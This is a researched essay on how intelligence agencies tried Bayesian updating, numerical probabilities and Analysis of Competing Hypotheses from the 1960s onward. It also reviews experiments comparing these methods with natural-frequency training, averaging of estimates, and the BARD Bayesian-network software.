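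By mid-September the odds were 3 to 1 against missiles, which agreed with the official estimate published that month. By the end of the first week of October they were even. American photographs confirmed the missiles about a week later.

The people who chose the ratios in 1967 knew how the crisis had ended. They tried to judge the evidence as an analyst would have in 1962, but nobody could check whether they had succeeded. The result also depended on the starting odds. Altogether, the evidence multiplied the odds by 10, so a start of 3 to 1 against would have ended in October at better than 3 to 1 in favor, while a start of 100 to 1 against would have ended at 10 to 1 against. Starting at 100 to 1 against would have been defensible, since the Soviet Union had never sent strategic missiles to another country, and aerial photography had failed to confirm any of the more than 200 earlier reports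 of missiles in Cuba.

### Six analysts in September 1969

Testing the method on a current question removes the problem of hindsight. In August 1969 several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably launch a major attack on China within a month. Fisk, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, recounts how six senior analysts from six CIA offices then took part in a comparison of calculated and intuitive estimates. On August 30 they gave the following probabilities of an attack in September:

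| Analyst | Starting probability |
|---|---|
| A | 20% |
| B | 85% |
| C | 40% |
| D | 25% |
| E | 35% |
| F | 20% |

Every week each analyst listed the events that had influenced his opinion, such as the absence of a call-up of Soviet reserves. The organizers merged the lists and tried to combine overlapping events. Some analysts disputed whether certain events had happened, so each analyst gave a probability that the event was real. He then judged how probable the event would be if an attack was coming and if none was. A modified version of Bayes' theorem turned these figures into a new probability of attack, which became the prior for the following week. Each analyst also gave an intuitive estimate every week.

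The Soviet Union did not attack. For five of the six analysts, the calculated probability had always been below the intuitive one, and Fisk concluded that in retrospect an official would have preferred to act on the calculated figures.

The calculated estimates were closer to the outcome than the intuitive ones, but any procedure that lowered the estimates would have passed this test, including subtracting ten points from each. Suppose an analyst put the chance of an attack at 30% by intuition and 15% by calculation. The corresponding chances of no attack were 70% and 85%, so the absence of an attack favors the calculation by a ratio of only about 1.2. An attack would have favored intuition by 2 to 1. The six analysts' estimates were not six independent tests, because they all predicted the same event from largely the same evidence. The intuitive estimates may not have been purely intuitive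 either, because the analysts were spending part of each week assigning conditional probabilities.

Analyst B was the exception. His calculated probability stayed above his intuitive one throughout the month, so the calculation did worse. To bring a prior of 85% down to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 23 times as likely without an attack as with one, and Analyst B did not think it was that strong. He treated a visit to Beijing by the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, as irrelevant, while Analyst E thought it a strong sign that there would be no war.

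The question was also less precise than the numbers. Fisk variously describes the event being forecast as an attempt to destroy China's nuclear facilities, a major offensive, a nuclear attack and the outbreak of a war. If the analysts had different events in mind, that might explain part of the gap between 20% and 85%.

Fisk valued the method mainly as a kind of accounting system, and did not claim the trial had shown that it produced better forecasts. Before the trial, analysts had accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and there was no record of who had considered what. Afterwards, anyone could see that Analysts B and E disagreed about Kosygin's visit. Analyst E wrote that exchanges between offices had previously been unsystematic, and that the exercise introduced participants to lines of analysis they had barely known about. Most of that benefit came from the shared list and the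 written judgments, which the analysts could have produced without any Bayesian calculation.

Zlotnick explains in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* why more trials of this kind would take a long time to show which method is better. A warning system has to be good at predicting sudden changes, but in most weeks nothing changes. Researchers can't test only the issues that will surprise everybody, because an issue they could pick in advance would not be a surprise. They would have to follow many quiet situations to collect a few useful cases, and a few would not be enough to show which method did better on average.

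### Problems with the evidence

The same article, published in 1972, describes several difficulties that came up in the CIA's tests. One was that evidence loses value over time. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders assured the world that their military aid to Cuba was defensive. An analyst might reasonably have counted this as evidence against missiles, but governments reconsider their decisions, and an assurance about policy in one month is weaker evidence about policy in the next. A running total keeps each item's original likelihood ratio unless somebody changes it. The analyst must either predict how fast each item will lose value or periodically reassess the old evidence.

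Another difficulty arose when the evidence could affect the outcome. President Kennedy warned several times in 1962 that the United States would take a grave view of strategic missiles in Cuba. An analyst applying Bayes' theorem mechanically might reason that Kennedy was more likely to issue such warnings if missiles were on the way, and so raise the odds of missiles. But Kennedy presumably hoped the warnings would deter the Soviet leaders, and deterrence would lower the odds.

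The theorem works here if the user gets the likelihoods right. Suppose that in 100 similar situations the president warns half the time, regardless of what he knows. Missiles follow in 5 of the 50 cases with a warning and in 15 of the 50 without one. A warning therefore precedes 25% of the shipments (5 of 20) and 56% of the cases with no shipment (45 of 80). The likelihood ratio is about 0.44, and the warning correctly lowers the probability of missiles from 20% to 10%. Very few people could produce that ratio by asking themselves how likely a warning would be if missiles were coming. Zlotnick suggested asking the analyst an easier question: if the odds had been even before the warning, what would they be now? The answer equals the likelihood ratio. But the analyst then has to judge the hypothesis directly, and avoiding that judgment was one of the method's attractions.

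A third problem concerned catch-all hypotheses. Zlotnick's example is a large country that threatens a small neighbor and finally invades. "No invasion" covers both a campaign of extreme pressure that stops short of war and a quieter outcome with no such campaign. By the time troops move to the border, the earlier threats and military alerts have nearly ruled out the quiet outcome, and a pressure campaign would include troop movements too. Some invented figures show the effect:

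| | Invasion | Extreme pressure only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Chance of threats and alerts | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| Probability after threats and alerts | 17% | 78% | 4% |
| Chance of troop movements | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Probability after troop movements | 20% | 80% | Under 1% |

If the troop movements had come first, they would have been twice as likely with an invasion as without one. Coming after the threats, they are only about 1.2 times as likely. The lower figure is correct, even though the movements look like an obvious warning in hindsight, because a government that wants its bluff to work will do most of the things it would do before an invasion. No method of combining the evidence can distinguish a bluff from preparation for an invasion until the government does something a bluffer wouldn't.

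Zlotnick thought the hardest problem was that analysts tend to doubt a report that contradicts what they already believe, which also affects NATO's credibility grades. When Cuban refugees said they had seen objects like medium-range missiles near Havana, an analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish would doubt them. To avoid this, Zlotnick had proposed in 1967 that analysts give such a report no reliability rating and ask only how much more likely unconfirmed refugee stories of this sort would be if missiles were coming than if they were not. A hundred stories could then count for more than one, but the analyst would still have to decide how many would circulate even without missiles.

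Zlotnick replied that all these problems also affect conventional analysis. An analyst writing an essay can rely on an outdated assurance or explain away troop movements just as easily, and the essay has no list of numbers to show the reader where it happened. This fairly answers the charge that Bayes' theorem creates the problems, but Zlotnick also concedes by it that much of the difficulty lies in judging the evidence, not in combining the judgments. He thought that more evidence of a kind that almost everyone would read the same way might help more than any formal logic.

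### Regular Bayesian reports

By 1974 two agencies were using the method in reports for policymakers. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), with help from the company Decisions and Designs, planned twelve experimental weekly forecasts of whether North Vietnam would launch a countrywide offensive in the South within 90 days. *Decision Theory Research* (Kelly, Peterson and colleagues, 1974) describes the work as it stood after seven forecasts. DIA analysts gave each significant item a likelihood ratio and plotted it on a chart showing the cumulative effect. They periodically reassessed old items and published a single line that the group had agreed on.

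Kelly and colleagues also compared this trial with one at another agency, where analysts gave their ratios without seeing the resulting odds. Some of those analysts gave ratios that raised the odds when they meant to lower them. They may have confused the chance of the evidence given an offensive with the chance of an offensive given the evidence, which is a common mistake. Showing analysts the running odds catches such errors, but it also makes it easy for them to adjust their ratios until the odds match what they already thought, and then the calculation can't correct their opinion.

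The CIA's Office of Political Research used Bayesian updating in three series of reports, on a North Vietnamese offensive, war between the Soviet Union and China, and war between Israel and its neighbors. The method was one of several from academia that the agency tried in the 1970s. Heuer, who ran the CIA's Methods and Forecasting Division, included this work in a book alongside studies of Rhodesia's future and left-wing voting in France.

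Schweitzer describes a routine in which, on the first day, the participating analysts submitted short summaries of anything they considered relevant, and a coordinator combined them into one list without the contributors' names. By the next day, each analyst had independently scored the items. If two items overlapped, the analyst was supposed to score only one. The report then included the evidence, a paragraph or two of text, and a graph of the probabilities with the range of opinion around them.

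The Middle East series had four hypotheses about the next 30 days: no major hostilities, a Syrian attack on Israel, an Israeli attack on an Arab state, and an Egyptian decision to abandon its disengagement agreement with Israel. The office knew that the hypotheses could overlap and left out other possibilities, but it treated them as a complete and exclusive set so that the calculation would work. Analysts generally began with a probability of 70% to 95% for no major hostilities.

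In a simplified example, an analyst starts with a 10% probability that Israel is planning to attack Syria. Israel's finance minister then says on the radio that the economic situation is one of war and scarcity, not peace and prosperity. The analyst judges that he would say this with 99% probability if an attack was planned and 80% if it wasn't. The calculation is:

0.10 × 0.99 ÷ (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.12

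A rise from 10% to 12% seems sensible for one gloomy remark, but eleven independent remarks, each with the same likelihood ratio of 1.24, would raise the probability above 50%. Schweitzer lists the ability of many small items to outweigh a large one as an advantage. However, a minister who thinks the economy is in trouble will probably say so more than once, and those remarks wouldn't be independent.

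The office claimed several other benefits. The method made analysts ask how well the evidence fitted hypotheses they didn't favor, and let them trace a disagreement to particular items of evidence. The calculated probabilities also moved away from 50% faster than the analysts' general impressions did, which unsettled the analysts at first, though most later said they agreed with the result. Readers liked the reports, but Schweitzer admits the short format and the graphs may have pleased them more than the quality of the estimates.

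The office had to modify the method to keep it going for months. Because the 30-day period kept moving forward, the office recalculated each time from the original intuitive probabilities, using only evidence from a fixed recent period. It also updated those starting probabilities occasionally. The modified method handled aging evidence rather crudely, since an item counted in full until it passed the cutoff and then not at all, and it made the final figure depend more on the intuitive prior.

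Some problems had more to do with the organization. Printing and mapmaking took about two days, so a report was at least three days old when readers received it, and Schweitzer considered the procedure too cumbersome for a crisis. A few analysts needed repeated retraining to handle probabilities sensibly. In the early reports, which showed each analyst's name beside his line on the graph, a few analysts manipulated their scores to get the result they wanted. The office mostly stopped this by moving the names to a separate chart where analysts could simply state their hunches.

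None of the hostilities the office hypothesized occurred while it was watching for them. Schweitzer says the calculations moved toward "no hostilities" earlier than intuition did, but this finding has the same weakness as the 1969 result. He acknowledged that the method's predictive value would be hard to know until one of the feared events happened.

### An Israeli experiment in 1975

The war of October 1973 took Israel by surprise, and no comparable surprise had occurred during the American researchers' live trials. Confidence in Israel's intelligence services was low after the war, and in early 1975 the foreign minister, Yigal Allon, wanted his own assessment of what would happen if the American-led negotiations with Egypt failed. Lanir and Kahneman (2006) recall how they organized it in *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975*. Lanir headed a new research center in the foreign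 ministry, and Kahneman was a psychologist at the Hebrew University.

Trained graduate students interviewed 19 experts, including intelligence analysts from the ministry, other ministry staff and academics. In interviews that averaged three hours, the students explained what a conditional probability was, and the experts judged how likely each of 22 events was if the talks succeeded and if they failed, and whether it mattered who got the blame. The events included all-out war with Syria, the end of Iranian oil supplies and a change of regime in Saudi Arabia. Conditional probabilities are also the main ingredient of a Bayesian calculation, but no one asked the experts to update a prior.

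The experts thought the failure of the talks would make war more likely, but would not affect the chance of a change of regime in Jordan or Saudi Arabia. When Lanir and Kahneman reread their report about thirty years later, they decided this couldn't be right. A war would destabilize the region's weaker governments, so anything that makes war more likely also makes a change of regime more likely. They concluded that the experts had answered an easier question, whether the failure of the talks would directly cause the event.

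This result is slightly less conclusive than suggested, because an indirect effect can be small. If failure raised the chance of war from 10% to 20%, and war raised the chance that a regime would fall from 10% to 40%, then failure would raise the chance of the regime falling from only 13% to 16%. An expert could easily round away three points. Still, all the probabilities were implausibly close to 50%, and the confusion described would seriously distort a Bayesian analysis. For example, if ministers' gloomy speeches and invasions both become more common when relations with a neighbor get worse, such a speech is evidence of an invasion even if neither causes the other. An expert who thinks only about direct causes will give it a likelihood ratio of 1.

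The officials who received the report were mostly indifferent to the numbers. When the ministry's director-general was told that failure would raise the probability of war with Syria by ten points, he answered, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." Allon politely called the probabilities interesting, but he found the report unusually helpful because a few of the judgments and arguments surprised him and made him think harder. The experts also said that the unfamiliar questions had forced them to rethink their views.

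### The Defense Intelligence Agency's percentages

Some American officials wanted numbers in intelligence reports. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, had complained repeatedly about the reports' vague language, and the DIA's director, General Samuel Wilson, wondered why analysts couldn't use percentages as weather forecasters did. In January 1976, the agency began printing percentages beside its judgments in some of its publications (Marchio, 2014, *If the Weatherman Can*). It also added a letter from A to C to show the analyst's confidence in the sources.

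The agency then asked 750 readers of one publication what they thought, and 128 replied. Most favored the percentages and said the figures increased their confidence in the judgments. Few liked the letters. Because only 17% replied, and people who cared about the percentages were probably more likely to answer, the survey can't show what most readers thought. In July the DIA adopted percentages for all major judgments in that publication and dropped the letters.

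The DIA's Vietnam forecasts had used likelihood ratios, but analysts who gave numerical probabilities in 1976 did not have to use Bayesian updating. They could reach a figure of 70% by calculation, discussion or guessing. The CIA's *Handbook of Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, issued in June 1975, encouraged both Bayesian updating and the use of numerical probabilities. According to Marchio, the handbook reported that analysts used to verbal probabilities learned to give numbers fairly easily, and warned that people tend to read too much precision into them. Learning to judge likelihoods consistently, as Bayesian updating requires, is much harder.

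### Why the efforts lapsed

The percentages remained in use until at least August 1977 and probably for about two more years. Marchio found no definitive explanation in the archives for why their use ended, but considers the departure of their supporters among the most important factors. The White House committee that had pressed for better treatment of uncertainty was abolished in 1976. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson that August. Congressional investigations, budget cuts and a series of foreign crises also occupied the agencies.

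Demand outside the Pentagon seems to have been weak. None of the 97 producers and readers of intelligence interviewed for an April 1977 CIA study mentioned the numerical scales as an example to follow. One DIA analyst from the period blamed poor training and the failure to track whether the judgments proved accurate. A CIA employee who took a statistics course that included Bayesian analysis found, back at his office, that nobody supported using any of it for political work.

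These are mainly reasons for abandoning percentages, and applying them to the Bayesian reports takes some guesswork. But printing a percentage requires no likelihoods, no complete list of hypotheses and no rule for old evidence, and the practice still faded. Institutional causes would therefore probably have ended the Bayesian reports even if the technical problems had been solved.

The technical problems probably explain why the reports were so easy to give up. For a few years, the CIA's participants had a handbook, a coordinator, retraining and an appreciative audience, which is much of the support that analysts supposedly lack. They could supply the numbers, but somebody still had to decide by hand which items overlapped, when evidence was too old and which hypotheses to include. The office could show its readers a good record of predicting that nothing would happen. Nobody knows whether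 the reports would have given earlier warning of a war, so we can't judge from these trials whether training and support improve analysts' conclusions. A single well-documented success might have persuaded Ellsworth's and Wilson's successors to continue.

Intelligence agencies also applied Bayes' rule to identifying military units, where analysts could use counts from known units instead of guesses. This suggests that the agencies weren't simply hostile to the mathematics.

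## Experiments on analytic methods and Bayesian aids

The CIA's field trials could not show whether Bayesian updating improved analysts' conclusions, because the wars the analysts were watching for did not happen. Psychologists avoid this problem by setting puzzles whose answers they can calculate.

### Revising too little

Ward Edwards, whose work helped inspire the CIA's trials, ran experiments in the 1960s with bags of poker chips. In a well-known version, one bag contains 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another contains the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, replacing each one before the next draw, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. Participants then estimate the probability that this is the mostly red bag.

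Most people say between 70% and 80%, but the correct answer is 97%. There are 4 more red chips than blue, and each extra one multiplies the odds by 7/3, which gives odds of about 30 to 1. An answer of 75% would be roughly right if there were only one extra red chip. Edwards called this underestimation conservatism.

People might underestimate what each chip tells them, combine the chips badly, or dislike giving extreme numbers. Edwards leaned toward the second explanation, so he wanted a computer to do the combining. This works only if people judge each item well. Ten independent items with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 multiply the odds by about 58, but if the analyst overstates each ratio as 2, the computer will multiply them by 1,024.

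Conservatism also appears with evidence that more closely resembles intelligence. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 Canadian graduates, none of them recruited as analysts, whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each file had a background check and two informants, with the letter and number grades that NATO services use. Before seeing the files, participants assigned a probability to each grade and to the words "likely" and "highly likely", so that the researchers could apply Bayes' theorem to each person's own numbers. The calculated probabilities averaged 33 percentage points from 50%, while the participants' own answers, adjusted so that each pair added up to 100%, averaged only 13. The difference was very large, at about one and a half standard deviations (*d* = 1.54).

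Some of that gap probably comes from the way people use numbers. Nearly a third of the participants gave at least one grade or phrase a probability of 0% or 100%. The researchers changed these to 0.01% and 99.99% to make the calculation possible, but an informant who is right 99.99% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 9,999. Someone who answers "100%" for a completely reliable informant may not mean anything so strong. Participants also gave informants of unknown reliability an average accuracy of 44%. Most presumably meant that they didn't know, but taken literally, the figure makes a claim from such an informant slight evidence that the opposite is true.

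People can also revise too much. In an online experiment with 255 people, Dewitt, Lagnado and Fenton (2018), in *Updating Prior Beliefs Based on Ambiguous Evidence*, described two nations that had each tested six missiles, one with four successes and the other with one. Another missile then exploded successfully on their border, and nobody knew whose it was. Estimates of both nations' skill should rise by two or three points. Among participants who weren't first asked whose missile it was, 35% raised their estimate only for the nation with the better record, and 14% raised both equally. Those who raised only the better nation's estimate had in effect used their prior to decide whose missile it was, and then counted the missile as support for that prior. Edwards's computer would not have prevented this mistake, because people make it before the computer combines their judgments.

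### How Analysis of Competing Hypotheses works

Intelligence services mostly adopted a simpler aid, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, who had published some of the CIA's Bayesian work, designed it to stop analysts from collecting support for a favorite explanation. ACH became one of the best-known structured analytic techniques, and American and British training manuals include it.

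*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes the method's eight steps. The analyst first lists the possible hypotheses, which should exclude one another, and then the relevant evidence, including anything that ought to have happened but didn't. Third, the analyst draws up a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Working across each row, the analyst marks the item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, or as not applicable, and can give a particularly compelling item a double mark. The analyst then deletes rows that don't help separate the hypotheses and reconsiders whether the list of hypotheses is right.

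In the fifth step, the analyst adds up the inconsistent marks in each column, ignoring the consistent ones, and provisionally treats the hypothesis with the fewest inconsistent marks as the most likely. The last three steps are to check whether the conclusion depends on a few doubtful items of evidence, to report it along with the reasons for rejecting the alternatives, and to list future events that would support or undermine it.

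Here is a small example. The percentages, which are not part of ACH, show how likely each item would be under each hypothesis.

| Evidence | Invasion | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Troops move toward the border | Consistent (90%) | Consistent (90%) |
| Field hospitals open | Consistent (60%) | Inconsistent (30%) |
| The army cancels leave | Consistent (80%) | Inconsistent (40%) |
| Reservists stay at home | Inconsistent (10%) | Consistent (90%) |
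| Inconsistent marks | 1 | 2 |

An analyst using ACH would delete the first row, because it fits both hypotheses equally, and would conclude that an invasion was more likely. Bayes' theorem gives the opposite answer. The hospitals and the cancelled leave each double the odds of invasion, but the reservists divide them by 9. Together these multiply the odds by 4/9, so if invasion and exercise were initially equally likely, the probability of invasion falls to 31%. Giving the reservists a double mark would only produce a tie, and ACH has no rule for whether a 10% chance should get one mark or two. Two analysts who agree on every percentage in the table can therefore reach different conclusions.

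Counting marks can also mislead when the priors are unequal. Without the row about reservists, the count is 0 to 2 in favor of invasion, and the evidence does favor invasion, by 4 to 1. But if the prior probability of invasion was 10%, the evidence raises it to only 31%, and an exercise is still more than twice as likely. When the priors are close and the items are about equally strong, counting marks and applying Bayes' theorem will usually pick the same hypothesis.

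Heuer ignored consistent marks because he thought evidence can disprove a hypothesis but not prove it. This makes sense for a universal claim such as "all swans are white," which one black swan refutes. But most intelligence questions concern a particular event, and a single report could rarely rule out an invasion. Comparing hypotheses row by row is a better idea because it makes the analyst ask how well the same item fits the rival explanation, which is the main question in informal Bayesian reasoning.

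### Tests of the technique

To test whether ACH helps, Dhami and colleagues recruited 50 trainee analysts at a British intelligence organization, with an average of 14 months' experience. A random half took a half-day ACH course before the experiment, and the others took it afterwards. Both groups had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and what percentage of its members had each of 12 characteristics, such as having a job or speaking a certain language. The man had taken a truth serum, so the analysts didn't have to worry about lies.

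The figures given to the analysts lead to quite different rankings, depending on the method:

| Tribe | Share of population | Inconsistent items | Probability ignoring population shares | Probability by Bayes' theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 5 | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 5 | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 5 | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 7 | 15% | 31% |

An item counts as inconsistent here if fewer than half of the tribe would match the man on it. The Acanda fit his characteristics best but are so rare that they are the least likely answer. Counting inconsistent items leaves three tribes tied and puts the Dengo last, although they are the second most likely. Counting the worst mismatches twice doesn't break the tie.

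The analysts did poorly with or without Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The correct choice was the Conda, picked by 9 of the 25 ACH users and 8 of the 24 untrained analysts who reached a conclusion. Guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. Only 3 ACH users took the population shares into account, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained analysts. ACH has no step for base rates, and the ACH course may have drawn attention away from them.

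Most of the ACH users also departed from the technique. Only 5 relied on inconsistent evidence alone, as they had been taught, while 19 added up both consistent and inconsistent evidence. The experiment therefore tests what happens when analysts take an ACH course, and is weaker evidence about ACH followed exactly. Following the rule exactly would not have helped much on this puzzle, though, because it leads to a three-way tie.

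The same 50 analysts also stated a probability for each tribe. The four figures should have added up to 100%, but their total averaged 154% without ACH and 177% with it. The stated probabilities differed from the Bayesian answer by an average of 21 percentage points per tribe without ACH and 26 with it, while random numbers would have been off by 33. The difference between the groups is moderate (*d* = 0.43) but not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 points in favor of ACH to 11 points against. A large benefit on this kind of task therefore looks unlikely, but the evidence that ACH does harm is weak. The researchers published these probabilities separately from the analysts' written answers, but the two sets of results count as one test of ACH.

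ACH users were, however, much better than the other group at judging which characteristics were most useful for telling the tribes apart. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group (*d* = 1.59). They seem to have learned something about the evidence by going through the table row by row, but this did not help them combine the items.

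Karvetski and Mandel had about half of their 227 participants use ACH on the graffiti cases. These cases had vaguer evidence and only two hypotheses, which partly addresses the complaint that the tribes puzzle was too tidy. ACH made no significant difference to how closely people's answers matched Bayes' theorem (*d* = 0.13) or how often they favored the same hypothesis as the theorem (*d* = 0.06). The six cases formed three pairs, with the roles of gang member and street artist reversed, so a consistent person should have given mirror-image answers within each pair. ACH users were slightly less consistent than the others, with an average difference of 22 points versus 18 (*d* = 0.20), a borderline significant result.

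The same article describes an earlier experiment in which ACH users tended to score two perfectly correlated clues as if they were separate evidence. Pointing out the overlap made this worse. A table with one row per item encourages this mistake, because it has nowhere to record that two rows share a source.

The bias that ACH is meant to correct may also be less common than its designers assumed. When 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets worked through problems with the evidence already marked as consistent or inconsistent, 66% weighed both kinds. 19% relied only on consistent evidence, and 15% only on inconsistent evidence, as ACH recommends. Nearly all of those who weighed both changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, but only a third of those who used inconsistent evidence alone did. The groups were small, and because the evidence was marked beforehand,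 the study could not detect bias in how people would have marked it themselves.

Even the layout of the table used in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) may matter. Among 161 students and staff at a British university, those who saw hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns were less likely to rely on supporting evidence alone than those who saw the usual ACH table or plain text. The experiment left out the rest of the technique.

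### ACH as a way to generate and record hypotheses

ACH's defenders can fairly object that these experiments don't test its main purpose, which they see as making analysts think of more explanations and leave a record that colleagues can argue with. Heuer also recommended it for groups, because the table shows where people disagree. The instructions for the tribes puzzle listed all four hypotheses, so nearly everyone in both groups considered all four, and ACH had little room to increase the number considered.

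The few experiments that come closer to this use are too small to be conclusive. Dhami and colleagues review studies of 27 junior engineers in which ACH users did not consistently produce more hypotheses than people using two other techniques. Neither of those techniques was designed mainly for testing hypotheses, and some people in the comparison group already knew ACH. In another study, nine groups of three students all used a shared version of ACH, so there was no comparison group.

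In the tribes experiment, 15 of the 25 ACH users checked whether their conclusion would survive a change in an assumption, while only one of the untrained analysts did. But only 16 of the ACH users reached a final conclusion that matched their own revised table, so the other nine tables would have given a supervisor a false record of how the analyst had decided. The untrained analysts' conclusions matched their earlier working in all 16 cases the researchers could check.

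Researchers could test the defenders' claim better by giving working analysts a messy file and a list of possible explanations that omits the true one, then counting how many in each group think of it.

### Frequencies, corrections and averages

Presenting the numbers differently seems to help more. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) taught 43 trainees at a Canadian military intelligence school to replace percentages with counts of cases, which psychologists call natural frequencies.

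In a standard example, about 1% of women screened for breast cancer have it, 80% of those with cancer test positive, and so do 9.6% of those without it. Given these percentages, most doctors in one study put the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer at around ten times the correct figure. The problem is easier with counts instead of percentages. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the other 990, about 95 test positive. So 8 of the 103 positive results, or about 8%, come from women with cancer.

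The trainees solved eight problems, watched a short tutorial that used tree diagrams of counts, and then solved eight matching problems. Each problem asked for the probabilities that a person belonged to each of two groups. These added up to 91% on average before the tutorial and 99% afterwards. Before the tutorial, 53% of trainees always chose the group they had just rated as more likely, while the rest contradicted their own probabilities at least once. After it, 83% always chose the group they had rated as more likely.

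The improvement gives some support to the view that analysts mainly lack training, but the experiment had no control group, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. Mandel tested the trainees immediately after the training, though he cites earlier studies in which the benefits of similar training lasted for five weeks to three months. The tutorial taught trainees to use base rates, but the test could not show whether they had learned to, because the two groups in each problem were always the same size, and ignoring equal base rates does not change the answer.

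Another approach corrects analysts' estimates afterwards without changing how they work. If someone gives four mutually exclusive hypotheses 30%, 40%, 50% and 40%, the total is 160%. Subtracting 15 points from each brings the total to 100% with the smallest overall change. This kind of correction cut the average error in the 50 British analysts' answers from 23 points to 15. Dividing each figure by the total instead cut it to 13.

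The correction removed the error caused by probabilities that didn't add up to 100%, but it left the typical analyst about as accurate as someone who hadn't read the file. Such a person, giving each tribe 25%, would have had an average error of 13.5 points.

Averaging did better, and the mean of all 50 corrected answers had an error of only 9 points. Averaging just two or three people's answers produced most of the gain. Averaging random numbers also reduces the error, because it pulls every estimate toward 25%. But as more analysts' answers went into the average, the ranking of the tribes also got closer to the correct one, which did not happen with random numbers. So the analysts did know something about the man's tribe, but individual mistakes had hidden it. Giving extra weight to people whose original figures added up properly did not help further.

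These corrections take very little effort, and an agency could apply them without teaching anyone Bayes' theorem. However, they require several people to answer the same numerical question separately. Analysts usually discuss a draft until they agree, so they may end up with a single opinion and nothing to average.

### Groups that build Bayesian networks

The best evidence for formal tools comes from BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi), software for reasoning with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each box represents an uncertain fact and arrows show which facts directly affect which others. Each box has a table of probabilities. When a user enters a piece of evidence, the software updates the probabilities for every box, accounting for the dependencies the arrows show.

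People find some of these updates hard. Suppose a lawn is wet whenever it has rained or the sprinkler has been on, and the chance of rain is 30% and of the sprinkler 20%. Seeing the wet lawn raises the sprinkler's probability to 45%. Learning that it rained should then return that probability to 20%, because the rain fully explains the wet grass, but people tend not to adjust their estimates properly. A Bayesian network makes the adjustment automatically. It can also show that two reports come from one source, which the ACH table can't.

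In the Delphi method, group members work separately and anonymously, see one another's answers, and then revise their own. According to *BARD* (2020), analysts use this method to choose the boxes, arrows and probabilities of a Bayesian network. A facilitator can help, and the BARD software drafts part of the written explanation.

Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, began their main trial with 256 members of the public. They randomly assigned 198 to 25 teams that used BARD after two hours of training, and 58 to work alone with Google's office software. The people working alone also learned pen-and-paper methods, including natural frequencies, that were good enough to solve the problems exactly. Over five weeks everyone tackled three problems. These were the results:

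| Problem | People working alone | BARD teams | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and Cancer | 3.5 of 13 marks | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| Kernel Error, part 1 | 4.1 of 18 | 8.4 | 2.2 for both parts |
| Kernel Error, part 2 | 2.8 of 16 | 9.8 | |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 2.2 of 22 | 5.0 | 1.4 for both parts |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 3.0 of 16 | 5.4 | |

The effect size is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation among people working alone. Effects this large are rare in research on reasoning. By comparison, the largest effects from a semester-long university course in drawing argument diagrams were about 0.6.

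The comparison favored BARD in several ways, most of which Korb and colleagues acknowledge. They chose problems "ideally suited" to Bayesian networks, and the problem texts supplied the probabilities. Psychologists on the BARD team wrote the Kernel Error and Cyberattack problems around known reasoning errors and also wrote their marking guides. The marking guide for the third problem followed the same format. Six outside markers scored the reports without being told which came from BARD, though the layout could reveal this. When the researchers disguised some reports as coming from the other group, the marks did not change noticeably.

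The trial also compared teams with individuals. An average of about five people took part in each team each week, and five people with ordinary software might also have beaten one person. An earlier experiment by the BARD researchers, *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, avoided this problem by comparing individuals who used a solo version of BARD with individuals who had only generic training in reasoning. Korb and colleagues report an effect of 0.8 in that experiment, which rose to 1.4 when the researchers counted only the answers to explicit questions. So the network itself seems to be useful, and the advantage doesn't seem to come only from teamwork or from report templates that remind people what to include.

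In both experiments, the BARD researchers set the problems and decided what counted as a good answer. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence agencies' research body, had funded BARD and three rival systems and planned an independent test of all four. The test relied on volunteers who received no significant payment, and so many dropped out of every group that the testers stopped early without usable data. Even in the BARD trial, which did pay participants, about half left before the end. Salaried analysts might be more persistent, but Johnston's interviews showed that they also have less time.

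No intelligence service appears to have publicly reported adopting BARD. The program that funded it ended in February 2020. IARPA's *Intelligence Value* cites SWARM, another team's tool for helping groups write and organize arguments, as an example of what the program achieved. About 100 Australian researchers used SWARM in spring 2020 to compare ways of relaxing COVID-19 restrictions.

### What puzzles can show about real work

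Dhami and colleagues argue that if ACH doesn't help on a neat puzzle, there is no reason to expect it to help on real problems, where evidence is ambiguous and sources may lie. This is a good argument about combining evidence, since counting inconsistent marks gave a poor ranking even on an easy puzzle. It is less convincing about the technique as a whole, because in real problems analysts must also think of the hypotheses, and ACH might help with that.

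The BARD results have the opposite limitation, because they show only that people using a Bayesian network can combine evidence well when somebody gives them the probabilities and a problem that fits in a diagram. An analyst watching a border would have to decide what goes into the network and estimate every number in it. If the analyst leaves out the possibility of a bluff, the software will give the wrong answer even though its arithmetic is correct.

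The researchers calculated the answer to the tribes problem by multiplying the 12 likelihoods as though the characteristics were independent within each tribe, but the instructions never said they were. In a real population, religious people might have larger families, and an analyst who counted one of these clues and then gave the other less weight would be right to disagree with the answer key. The researchers looked for signs that the analysts had reasoned this way and found none.

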